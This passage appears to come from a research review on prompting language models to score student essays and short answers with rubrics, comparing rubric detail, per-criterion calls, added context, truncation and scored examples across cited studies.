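Full descriptions helped every model on the holistic task but made every model slightly worse on DREsS. The ELLIPSE results are less clear. Only two of the five models did worse with full descriptions, and only Llama 3.1 70B did much worse. The two GPT-OSS models performed close to chance level with either prompt, so their small changes mean little.

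Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another, while a long description of a single overall score helps the model form one judgement. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, ELLIPSE consists of essays by English learners, while ASAP 2.0 covers US students generally.

### The long rubric moved the scores more than the ranking

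Solving Uto's approximation of QWK for the correlation shows whether the long rubric changed how well a model ranked the essays or only how high it scored them.

With full descriptions instead of names only, Llama 3.1 70B's cohesion scores on ELLIPSE were lower on average, but it ranked the essays about as well. With names only, QWK was 0.566, the bias was −0.12, and the standard deviations were 0.56 for the model's scores and 0.66 for the human scores, which together imply a correlation of 0.58. With full descriptions, QWK fell to 0.412 and the bias grew to −0.55, but the implied correlation was 0.59.

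The same calculation for all ten scores in the three datasets gives these averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

| | Bias, names | Bias, full | Implied correlation, names | Implied correlation, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE | −0.66 | −0.83 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DREsS | −0.19 | −0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, and they obscure one real loss on syntax, where the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Still, the gain on ASAP 2.0 and the drop on ELLIPSE seem to have little to do with how well the model distinguished good essays from bad ones. The results for the other four models fit this explanation, since whenever their QWK changed, it rose if the bias moved towards zero and fell if the bias moved away.

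A constant bias is much easier to fix than a bad ranking. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the bias from a small set of human-scored essays and subtracting it from the model's scores. This correction may improve agreement with human scorers more than choosing between a short and a long rubric.

The full descriptions also seem to have taught the model the scale. On ASAP 2.0, exact agreement rose from 17.4% with the short prompt to 47.1% with the full descriptions. The short prompt's MAE was 0.73. If every score had been a whole number, each miss would have been at least one point and the MAE at least 0.83. The model must therefore have given some scores between whole points, although the prompt asked for steps of 1.0.

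Llama 3.1 70B made its largest errors on grammar and conventions. Given only the criteria's names, it scored them 1.04 and 1.05 points below the human raters on ELLIPSE's scale of 1 to 5, compared with 0.12 points below for cohesion. It matched the human score on only about 7% of essays. Full descriptions barely narrowed the gaps, to 0.95 and 1.03 points. Yet the implied correlations for these two criteria, 0.50 and 0.52, are higher than the 0.44 for vocabulary, so the model ranks essays on grammar reasonably well but scores them about a point too low.

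Kucia and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Human raters may forgive errors that leave the meaning clear. The model may also have applied a native speaker's standard, because the prompt did not mention that the writers were learning English. Stating in the prompt that the whole test is for English learners would be an easy way to check the second reason.

A more detailed rubric can raise scores as well as lower them. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three prompts on TOEFL11, a set of 12,100 essays by English learners that experts had rated low, medium or high. The first prompt included the official 375-word rubric, the second a 78-word summary of it, and the third only a scale from 0 to 5.

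For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, both the summary and the full rubric were better than no rubric, and the full rubric was at most 0.01 QWK better than the summary. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse with each addition of detail because it gave higher scores. The summary also used far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the full rubric. GPT-4o mini's prompts averaged 502 tokens with no rubric, 619 with the summary and 993 with the full rubric.

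Paraphrasing a rubric without changing its level of detail can change how harshly a model scores relative to other models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had up to 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, score essays with an original and a paraphrased rubric. The ranking of models by severity stayed nearly the same for Portuguese essays but changed considerably for English ones.

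### Detail that names what to look for

Word count may be a poor way to compare rubrics, since a long rubric can still be vague. An early experiment suggested that the right amount of detail depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's models to score 40 answers to each of six university questions on operating systems. The coarse rubric contained only the standard answer, and the fine one added rules for awarding points. The fine rubric lowered the mean absolute error on four questions (from 6.97 to 4.51 on the first), left it unchanged on one and raised it on one.

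The fine rubric raised MAE on five of six simpler questions from Mohler, an older computer science dataset, in one case from 0.78 to 1.67. Xie and colleagues argue that a model can already judge simple answers without extra rules, which only constrain it.

The origin of the rubrics could also explain the result. Teaching assistants had marked the operating systems answers using the fine rubric. The Mohler data came with no such rubric, so a language model wrote one that the original raters never saw. A rubric that differs from the one the raters used could easily lower agreement with their scores, however simple the question.

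Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, looked at what the detail in a rubric describes. One of their statistics questions asks how to decide, from a note-identification test, whether a student has a good ear for music. An answer earns two points if it names or paraphrases a suitable inferential method, such as a binomial procedure, one point if it draws a conclusion from the proportion of correct notes alone, and none if it relies on a single note. By contrast, the rubric for an ASAP reading item gives two points to an answer that "fulfills all the requirements of the task", which could apply to almost any question.

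With GPT-4o mini, the concept-based rubrics beat prompts with up to 15 scored examples on two sets of statistics answers, by roughly 10% and 8%. On six ASAP items, the generic rubrics did no better than the weakest of the example-based prompts. The subjects and students also differed, so a cleaner test would use both kinds of rubric on the same items. But the result makes sense, because a generic rubric gives the model no new information about the item.

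A model can also use scored work to add detail that a rubric lacks. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, had models score ten essays at a time, compare the results with the human scores and rewrite the rubric. They kept a new version only if it raised QWK on 100 other essays. After ten rounds, they tested the best version on essays they had not used in the process.

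| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One line | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The one-line rubric was only an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 6 on its content. After revision, it outperformed the official rubric on both datasets. The revised versions contained explicit rules that linked an observed feature to a score.

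Among five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, revising the rubric helped four on ASAP and two on TOEFL11. The ASAP test covered only 179 essays from one writing task. The method also needs 200 human-scored essays. Because the process rewards only agreement with human raters, the new rubric may reflect their habits rather than what the institution means by good writing, so someone has to read it before students' scores depend on it.

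### One call for all criteria or one call each

When a model scores several criteria in one call, each score can influence the ones that follow. A model that has just given a 2 for ideas may be more likely to give a 2 for organisation. Human raters show a similar tendency, called the halo effect. Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps the model from seeing its earlier scores.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether this improves agreement. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, scored essays from three ASAP writing tasks. A companion dataset provides human scores for five criteria on the first task, an argumentative one, and for four on each of the other two, which ask about a source text. That makes 13 criteria in all. The researchers compared three set-ups:

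- All the criteria in one call.
- One call for each criterion.
- An edited rubric, which kept the separate calls and added three scored examples (a strong, a middling and a weak essay) and further guidance, such as how to treat unfinished work.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of essays and asks whether the model and the human raters put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + H) × (C + D + M))

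C is the number of pairs that the humans and the model put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. H is the number of pairs that only the humans scored equally, and M is the number that only the model scored equally.

Suppose humans give four essays 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the model gives them 1.4, 2.8, 2.5 and 3.6. Of the six pairs, four are in the same order, one is reversed and one is tied in the human scores, so τ = (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. Like correlation, τ doesn't measure how severely the model scores overall, so it wouldn't show the shifts behind Kucia and colleagues' results.

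Tau values also look low beside QWK values. In the example, a model that ordered every untied pair correctly would still reach only 0.91, because it gave different scores to two essays that the humans had tied. Huynh and colleagues' models constantly did the same, because they produced fractional scores (averages of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each).

Averaged over the 13 criteria, tau came out as follows:

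| | All in one call | One call each | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call significantly improved Llama's scoring on 11 criteria and made no significant difference on the other two. For GPT-4o, it made almost no difference on average. GPT-4o did significantly better on six criteria, such as organisation (0.448 to 0.497), and significantly worse on four: conventions in the argumentative task, content in both source-based tasks, and adherence to the writing task in one of the source-based tasks. The largest drop was on content, from 0.652 to 0.610.

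The halo explanation fits these losses only in part. Content came first in its lists, so no earlier score could influence it, but that doesn't explain why it did better when scored with the other criteria. Perhaps the descriptions of those criteria helped GPT-4o identify what content was not meant to cover. Conventions came last in its list, where earlier scores should have had the most influence, yet it also did better in the shared call.

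Huynh and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be lower for criteria in the middle of the list. Position may have little to do with this, because the language criterion, which was third in both source-based lists, also had the lowest tau when it was scored in a separate call. Shuffling the order of the criteria would show whether position matters.

The effect was much larger when the same models answered yes or no to whether machine-written text had followed each instruction in a list. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with a shared call. In the shared call, the models drifted towards answering "yes" to everything. A rubric of many yes-or-no checks may therefore benefit more from separate calls than one with four or five graded criteria, although nobody has shown this for student work.

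Sunkavalli measured the halo effect directly, as the correlation that remains between a language model's scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounts for essay quality, criterion difficulty and scorer severity. Six low-cost models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored Portuguese exam essays on five criteria. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 and lowered the correlation for five of the six models.

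A model with less halo won't necessarily agree better with human reference scores, and could agree less, because those scores show halo too. In the Portuguese data, the human scores had a halo of 0.48. When Sunkavalli compared models with trained raters on two ASAP writing tasks, no model showed more halo than both human raters.

With the edited rubric, GPT-4o's tau was higher on all 13 criteria than in either other set-up. On word choice, tau rose from 0.452 with plain separate calls to 0.554 with the edited rubric. Llama gained significantly on two criteria and lost significantly on three, all in the argumentative task. The edited rubric added guidance and examples together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

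### Whether the model follows the rubric

A model can agree with human raters without applying the criteria it was given. For each of two statistics datasets, Wei and colleagues examined 50 answers that GPT-4o mini and the human raters had labeled differently. The human label fit the rubric better for 76% of these answers in one dataset and 90% in the other.

The model's explanations for these scores often relied on clarity or style (46% and 76%), although the prompt included an instruction to put understanding ahead of expression. The shares were lower (26% and 38%) in a sample of partially correct answers where model and human agreed. So even a concrete rubric with an explicit instruction doesn't stop a model from rewarding clarity or style.

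In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for the criteria inside 25 open models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, using responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. They had a larger model damage each of 26 strong responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters, working separately, correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 versions.

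Comparing a model's internal activity on the intact and damaged versions gives a "direction" for each criterion, which is a pattern of activity associated with doing well on it. These directions were partly distinct for the two longer writing tasks, so the models represented criteria such as grammar and cohesion somewhat differently.

Huang and colleagues then added a direction to the model's internal activity while it scored a damaged response. If the model weighed each criterion separately, adding the grammar direction should help a response with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does. But the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the matching direction's effect. Most of the directions raised scores in the same general way, whichever criterion was damaged. Spelling and punctuation had the largest effect,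 and relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

The experiment changed the models' activity and left the prompt alone, so it doesn't show what happens when someone rewrites a rubric. The models were also small base models, not trained to follow instructions, and most agreed only modestly with human raters, but the seven that agreed best behaved in the same way. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the models blur criteria that the rubric separates or have learned the halo effect in human scoring. In either case, scores labelled "grammar" and "cohesion" are not enough to show that the model measured those things separately. A teacher can run a simpler version of the test by damaging one feature of a few essays and checking which scores fall.

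### Combining criterion scores and counting calls

Scoring each criterion may be wasted effort if only an overall score is needed. Huynh and colleagues compared human overall scores with the model's direct overall scores and with a ranking of the essays based on the model's criterion scores. Both methods used three scored examples.

| Tau with human overall scores | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, combined | Llama, direct | Llama, combined |
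|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (argument) | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Task 4 (source-based) | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Task 6 (source-based) | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |

Only one of the six gaps is large, and it favours the direct score. Part of the reason may be the rule used to combine the criterion scores, Pareto dominance. Under this rule, essay A ranks above essay B only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. If A scores 5 and 3 and B scores 4 and 4, neither ranks above the other. The rule needs no weights for the criteria, but it leaves more pairs unranked as the number of criteria grows, and task 1 has the most criteria.

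The criteria also have to match the overall score. On task 1, raters were supposed to ignore spelling and grammar errors when giving the overall score, but conventions was one of the five criteria. Even the human criterion scores, combined in the same way, had a tau of only 0.591 with the human overall scores on that task.

Most institutions will add the criterion scores or take a weighted average, so the bias on each criterion carries through to the total. When Llama 3.1 70B is given only the criterion names, its six ELLIPSE scores add up to about 4 points too low out of 30. With full descriptions, the total is about 5 points too low. Correcting each criterion score before adding is better than correcting the total, because it also fixes the separate scores that students see. Calculating the total in ordinary code, with the institution's chosen weights, is safer than asking the model for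 it.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more because every call has to include the essay and the instruction. With prompts the size of Yoshida's for GPT-4o mini, splitting the full rubric evenly over six calls would take about 3,500 input tokens per essay instead of 1,000, and 200 essays would need 1,200 calls instead of 200. A model that reasons before it answers would also reason six times per essay.

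For a holistic score, a single call with the full level descriptions is the sensible starting point. Separate calls are worth testing when students or teachers will act on the individual criterion scores, especially with a cheaper model. If separate calls improve agreement with human scores on only some criteria, as with GPT-4o, those criteria can have their own calls while the rest share one.

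## Adding source texts, model answers and other material

The claim that a long context makes scoring less accurate could be about long student responses, large amounts of supporting material, or the total length of the prompt. These often change together. A model answer gives the language model useful information but also lengthens the prompt, while a long essay lengthens the prompt without adding any supporting material.

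If the prompt leaves out something the rubric depends on, the model has to guess. For example, without the story about Rose, it can't tell whether a detail comes from the story or the student made it up. If the prompt includes a model answer, the language model may treat it as the only right one and mark down good alternatives. Length can also affect the score, because a program may cut off the end of a long response, and the model may make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt.

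It isn't always obvious when a prompt lacks evidence the model needs for scoring. On the two programming exams, Habibullah and colleagues gave the models each student's code but not its output, such as printed results and plots, and didn't run the code. The strict preamble banned partial credit for code that doesn't run, so the models had to guess whether each student's code ran.

Like the rubric, supporting material has to match what the human raters used. On the machine learning exam, the totals in the marking scheme's headings did not match its task tables for all three questions, and two corrections went out by email during grading. The researchers followed the tables and included the corrections. Pasting the original file into the prompt would have given the models a different standard from the graders'.

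### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

Each prompt on the vision exam ran to about 22,000 characters, and half to two thirds of that was reference material that stayed the same for every student. To see which parts mattered, Habibullah and colleagues kept the neutral instruction and removed one part at a time for five models. The table shows what happened when they removed the reference solution. (The gemini-3-flash-preview figures cover only the first 100 students.)

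| Model | Vision exam, bias | Vision exam, MAE | Machine learning exam, bias | Machine learning exam, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 → +3.30 | 3.34 → 4.13 | +5.98 → +12.16 | 7.53 → 12.46 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | −0.18 → +0.71 | 1.23 → 1.63 | +3.04 → +3.51 | 3.87 → 4.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −4.84 → +2.16 | 5.68 → 4.29 | +3.77 → +5.57 | 6.88 → 7.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | −2.70 → +1.29 | 4.50 → 3.60 | +10.44 → +11.53 | 11.12 → 11.96 |
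| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −7.35 → −1.56 | 7.49 → 3.12 | −0.21 → +1.20 | 4.57 → 4.73 |

Without the solution, every model gave higher marks on both exams. The effect on accuracy depended on whether the model had already been marking too low or too high. The three Qwen models had been marking the vision exam too low, so higher marks brought them closer to the human graders. On the machine learning exam, four of the five models were already too generous and the fifth had almost no bias, so none improved. The strict preamble, which lowered marks, had likewise helped only where models had been too generous.

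On the vision exam, Flash-Lite's MAE rose by only 0.79 points, but its average mark rose by about 5 points out of 35, so its marking went from slightly harsh to clearly lenient.

The strongest evidence for leaving the solution out comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose error on the vision exam fell by more than half without it. In its written rationales, the model often took off marks for harmless differences from the solution, such as other variable names or a different order of layers in a neural network. It may have compared the code with the solution too literally, although the researchers offer this as an informal observation. Removing the solution didn't improve the model's accuracy on the machine learning exam, so it doesn't always follow the solution too closely. Nearly all of its error on the vision exam came from marking too harshly (a bias of −7.35 with an MAE of 7.49), so correcting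 the bias might have helped as much as removing the solution.

The grading guidelines, which only the vision exam had, mattered less. Flash-Lite's MAE was 3.34 with or without them. Without them, gemini-3-flash-preview did a little worse (its MAE rose from 1.23 to 1.60), while the three Qwen models did better (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's fell from 7.49 to 5.86). All five models gave higher marks without the guidelines, as they had without the solution.

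Removing the breakdown of points changed MAE by at most 0.3 on the vision exam. The rubric stayed in the prompt, so the models still had most of the same information. The effects were somewhat larger on the machine learning exam, where Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B improved from 11.12 to 9.13 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worsened from 6.88 to 7.55.

The breakdown mattered much more under the strict instruction. For GLM-4-32B on the vision exam, removing the breakdown raised MAE by 5.92 points with the strict instruction but lowered it by 0.17 with the neutral one. Anyone who trims a prompt to save money should therefore test the trimmed version with the exact instruction they plan to use.

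Every removal also shortened the prompt, so length could have caused some of these changes. For Flash-Lite it probably didn't, because removing the guidelines or the breakdown hardly changed the marks. The content of the solution is a more likely cause.

### Austrian school-leaving essays

In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) concluded more specifically that models score long responses more accurately with less added context, and short responses with more. Their data came from the national school-leaving exam in German. Each student writes a longer and a shorter text, and a grader marks each from 1 (best) to 5 (fail) for content, structure, language norms and style. Only 101 of the 173 exams were usable, mainly because the software couldn't read the handwritten ones.

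The researchers tried four open models, but three performed too badly to continue with. Mixtral gave almost every text a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 32B failed to return a valid reply for 50 of the 101 exams. The remaining results all come from Llama 3.3 70B.

The added material was other students' graded essays. In some runs, a search program picked the essays most similar to the one being scored. In others, the model first graded a fixed set of essays, receiving the correct grades after each one, and then scored the new essay. The table gives QWK, averaged over the four criteria.

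| Graded essays in the prompt | Longer text | Shorter text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1 most similar | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 4 most similar | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 7 most similar | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 5 similar, one for each grade | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 10 similar, two for each grade | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 3 fixed, graded in turn | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 5 fixed, graded in turn | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The runs with similar essays weakly support the conclusion. Going from one essay to seven lowered agreement on the longer text and raised it slightly on the shorter one. The runs with fixed essays don't support it on QWK, which was lower with five essays than with three on every criterion of both texts. They fit a little better on exact agreement, which fell from about 38% to 31% on the longer text and rose from 21% to 23% on the shorter one.

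Kubesch and colleagues then acted on their conclusion and used three fixed essays for the longer text and five for the shorter one. This run repeated two settings they had already tried, which makes it a useful check on chance variation. The longer text came out at 0.51, against 0.45 before. The shorter text came out at 0.25, against 0.12 before. A gap of 0.13 between two runs of the same setting is larger than any of the gains on the shorter text from adding more similar essays. (Part of it may come from the sample. The reported percentages fit about 80 exams for the first five-essay run and 101 for the mixed run.)

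Even without this problem, the study couldn't show that length caused the effect. The longer and shorter texts belong to different genres, such as a literary interpretation and a letter to the editor. Adding graded essays also shows the model the grading standard as well as lengthening the prompt. The researchers also added texts made of random words, which lengthen the prompt without giving the model useful information. They saw no improvement but reported no figures for this test.

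Agreement was low throughout. With no graded essays, Llama matched the human's final grade on 20.8% of exams, and picking one of five grades at random would match 20%. The highest match rate was 40.6% for any single criterion and 32.8% for the final grade. The 32.8% came from a run that asked for step-by-step reasoning and seems to have covered only 58 exams. Only one person graded each exam, so these rates can't be compared with agreement between human graders. The researchers conclude that the models are not accurate enough for real grading. I would treat their advice on context length as a hypothesis to test with a stronger model.

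The extra material also increased processing time. On the researchers' hardware, Llama took about 240 seconds per pair of texts, and up to 750 seconds with the longest prompts.

### Long responses and truncation

Longer essays tend to be better. Chakravarty (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context*, cites a correlation of about 0.70 between length and human score in the original ASAP essays. If a model agrees less with human raters on long essays, the cause could therefore be the essays' quality rather than their length.

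Lengthening the same response avoids this. The responses in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) came from a test of personal and professional skills, such as handling a conflict in a group project. GPT-5-series models identified relevant features in each response, and a regression model turned the features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers added text to 545 responses and scored them again.

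| Added text | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 |
| A second copy of the whole response | 107.4 | 2.82 |

Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged. Including the response twice lowered the average by 0.29 points. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite an older scorer that raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale when essays appeared twice. The stock phrase raised scores slightly, so a few well-chosen words can have more effect than a lot of padding. The responses were short and the system consisted of more than a single prompt, so a scorer that prompts a model directly for the score needs its own test.

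Many of the language models that came before today's chatbots could read only 512 tokens, which made truncation a serious problem. The essays in ASAP 2.0 average 436 tokens, but the longest has 4,512 (Hua, Jiao and Wang, 2025, *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring*). If a program keeps only the first 512 tokens, two essays that are identical up to that point get the same score, even if one of them has no conclusion.

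This loss barely shows in QWK. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* compared models fine-tuned on ASAP 2.0. DeBERTa, which reads 512 tokens, reached a QWK of 0.790. Longformer, the best of the models that can read much longer texts, reached 0.798, while XLNet, another long-text model, reached only 0.784. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. But it shows that a scorer can miss the end of many long essays and still achieve a similar QWK, presumably because most essays fit within the limit and the opening of an essay says a lot about its quality. The main objection to truncation is that the score can't reflect the whole rubric, which covers organisation, because a model can't judge the organisation of an essay it has only partly read.

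Hua and colleagues tried a different workaround: they had GPT-5 shorten long essays to 512 tokens before a smaller model scored them. Their best system reached a QWK of 0.888, against 0.822 for the best earlier system that used truncation. However, the new system was also trained on outside essays, which they acknowledge may explain part of the gain. In a simpler comparison, RoBERTa on its own had a QWK of 0.76 with truncated essays and 0.84 with GPT-5's summaries.

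I would still be wary of scoring summaries. GPT-5 was told not to improve the essay, but a summary leaves out repetition and probably corrects spelling and grammar errors, all of which human raters see. The summaries also cost more than $1,350.

Current models make both workarounds unnecessary for ordinary essays. Hua and colleagues list context limits for three models from early 2025: 200,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 and about a million for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest essay in ASAP 2.0 would take up less than 0.5% of a million-token limit.

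Text can still go missing elsewhere. A scanner may skip a page, or the program that builds the prompt may have its own limit. The model's reply can also reach its maximum length before it is complete. When Habibullah and colleagues added two scored examples per question to Flash-Lite's prompt on the machine learning exam, calls for 334 students failed permanently, although the prompts were well below the model's input limit. In the surviving logs, mostly from that exam's Gemini runs, 705 of 709 failures were replies that had reached their maximum length.

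Those failures also distorted the sample. The students lost from it had an average human mark of 32.78, compared with 28.02 for those who remained. The researchers therefore compared the two prompts only on the 679 students scored with both, so that the loss of stronger students would not be confused with the effect of the examples.

A simple way to check for missing text is to have the model copy out the last sentence of each student response in a trial run, then to compare the copy with the original. When a reply fails, the program should log the reason and the score human raters gave that student.

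### Where material sits in a long prompt

Advice to put the rubric at the start or end of a prompt usually comes from a finding known as "lost in the middle". According to Tian and colleagues, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models used information best at the beginning and end of a long context and worst in the middle, so that performance plotted against position forms a U shape.

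The finding comes from models that are now several generations old, and it may or may not still hold for the models of December 2026. A model with a larger input limit can accept more text but doesn't necessarily use it evenly. Scoring prompts are also fairly short by current standards. The longest one on the vision exam had about 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the model's input limit.

The general finding may also not hold for rubric scoring. Tian and colleagues note that researchers had not systematically varied the order of information in scoring prompts while keeping everything else the same.

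The effect of position is easy to test, because rearranging a prompt changes neither its content nor its length. In the usual order, the source text, the model answer and often the rubric are in the middle. Someone could score the same 100 responses three times, with the rubric straight after the instruction, then between the source text and the model answer, then just before the response. If the scores hardly change, the order can be whatever is most convenient. If agreement drops when the rubric is in the middle, it can go in one of the other two positions.

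### Several responses in one prompt

Putting several students' responses in one prompt saves money because the shared material appears only once. Suppose a prompt has 22,000 characters and 60% of them are the same for every student. Ten separate calls would use 220,000 characters. One call with all ten responses would use 13,200 shared characters and 88,000 characters of student work, which is 54% fewer characters in total.

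Grading responses in a batch risks making a student's score depend on the other students' work. In the Austrian study, Kubesch and colleagues reported that when the model had graded other essays in the same conversation, very good or very bad ones often pulled its next grades towards them. Those essays came with human grades, which responses in a batch don't have, so the effect may be weaker in a batch. The model may also skip a student or attach a score to the wrong one when a single call returns ten scores.

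To test whether the other responses in a prompt affect a score, a school could take 30 responses of middling quality and score each one alone, then among nine weak responses, then among nine strong ones. Each response should get about the same score all three times. Many providers charge less when successive prompts begin with the same text, so scoring each response in a separate call, with the shared material first, can keep much of the saving from batching without mixing students' work.

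### Long transcripts

Transcripts of lessons and tutoring sessions are long, and only a few lines may bear on a given criterion. The Khan Academy conversations that Frohn used are the closest case so far, but Frohn set out to compare levels of reasoning, not lengths of conversation.

With a transcript, it helps to number the turns and have the model cite the relevant ones before it gives a verdict. A person can then check a few citations without reading the whole session. Scoring the transcript in separate pieces works for a criterion such as "the student explains why the method works", because one good explanation anywhere is enough, but not for a criterion about progress, which requires comparing the start of the session with the end.

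To test whether transcript length is the problem, human raters can mark the turns that decided their score, and the model can score both the full transcript and a version with only those turns. If the model misses an explanation in the full transcript but credits it in the short version, it can apply the criterion but failed to find the evidence. If it gets both versions wrong, shortening transcripts won't help, and it makes more sense to check the wording of the criterion.

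### Separating length from content

Most comparisons can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content because adding or removing useful material also changes the length of the prompt. A better design has the model score the same student responses with short relevant material, long relevant material, short irrelevant material, long irrelevant material, and no added material.

For a history question, for example, the short relevant text is a 100-word model answer, and the long one makes the same points in 1,000 words so that only the length changes. The irrelevant texts are 100 and 1,000 words of material that shouldn't affect the scores, such as exam regulations. A model answer to a different question would be a poor choice because the language model might mark students against it.

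Suppose that the five versions give these values of MAE on a 10-point question:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant material** | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| **Irrelevant material** | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| **Nothing added** | 1.10 | |

At either length, relevant material lowers the error by 0.30 compared with irrelevant material. The extra 900 words raise it by 0.12, whether or not they are relevant. Researchers who compared only the long model answer with no model answer would find an improvement of 0.18 and conclude that more context helps, without learning that a shorter answer helps more.

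Real results may be less clear-cut. If extra length lowers accuracy only when the material is relevant, the longer model answer itself may be the cause, perhaps because it gives the language model more details to compare too literally. If extra length lowers accuracy only when the material is irrelevant, the added text may be distracting the model. Bias should be compared in the same way as MAE, since the reference solutions on the programming exams mainly changed how harshly the models marked.

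The design can also show whether the effect depends on response length, which was the Austrian researchers' question. The sample should include short and long responses at each human score, so that the long ones aren't simply the better ones. With 200 responses, five versions and three runs of each, the test takes 3,000 calls. The repeated runs are worth including because, without them, a difference like the one between the two Austrian runs could be mistaken for an effect of length.

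## How many scored examples to include

A rubric can't settle every borderline case. Suppose a biology rubric gives a point for explaining that less oxygen reaches the muscles, and a student writes that the blood "can't bring what the body needs". Two scored answers, one that just earned the point and one that just missed it, would show the model where the human raters drew the line.

Scored examples can also show the model how strictly human raters score. Llama 3.1 70B scored English learners' grammar about a point lower than human raters did, even when its prompt described every score level in full. Adding an essay that was full of errors but had a human score of 4 might have corrected this.

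The number of boundaries between scores gives a rough idea of how many examples a prompt needs. A yes-or-no criterion has one boundary, which two examples can mark, one on each side. A scale from 1 to 6 has five boundaries, and marking each from both sides takes ten examples. Randomly chosen examples rarely lie close to a boundary, which is one reason more of them might help. Depending on the study, "ten examples" can mean ten in the whole prompt, ten for each criterion or ten for each score.

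### Errors on partly correct answers

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) tested several numbers of scored examples on two high-school biology questions in Hebrew. One asks how carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder, and the other asks how anaemia does. Each answer earns 0 to 10 points on a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria. The expert who wrote the rubric marked 152 students' answers to provide the human reference scores.

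Each criterion had its own prompt. The researchers picked its examples at random from earlier students' answers, half that met the criterion and half that did not. Each model judged every criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers tested GPT-4o with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 examples per criterion. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then their makers' newest models, only with 10 because these models cost more.

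For comparison, a second expert and DictaBERT, a small Hebrew model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 669 other students' work, also marked the same answers. The table shows how many of the ten criteria each scorer marked differently from the first expert. The overall averages give every score from 0 to 10 equal weight, and the other columns average the results for answers that the first expert scored 4, 5 or 6.

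| Scorer | Smoking, all scores | Smoking, scores 4–6 | Anaemia, all scores | Anaemia, scores 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2 examples | 1.89 | 3.22 | 2.01 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o, 4 examples | 1.50 | 2.58 | 1.69 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o, 6 examples | 1.51 | 2.64 | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o, 8 examples | 1.58 | 2.91 | 1.48 | 2.63 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 1.40 | 2.33 | 1.38 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.2, 10 examples | 1.66 | 2.64 | 1.42 | 2.48 |
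| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 examples | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.86 | 4.10 |
| DictaBERT, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| Second expert | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

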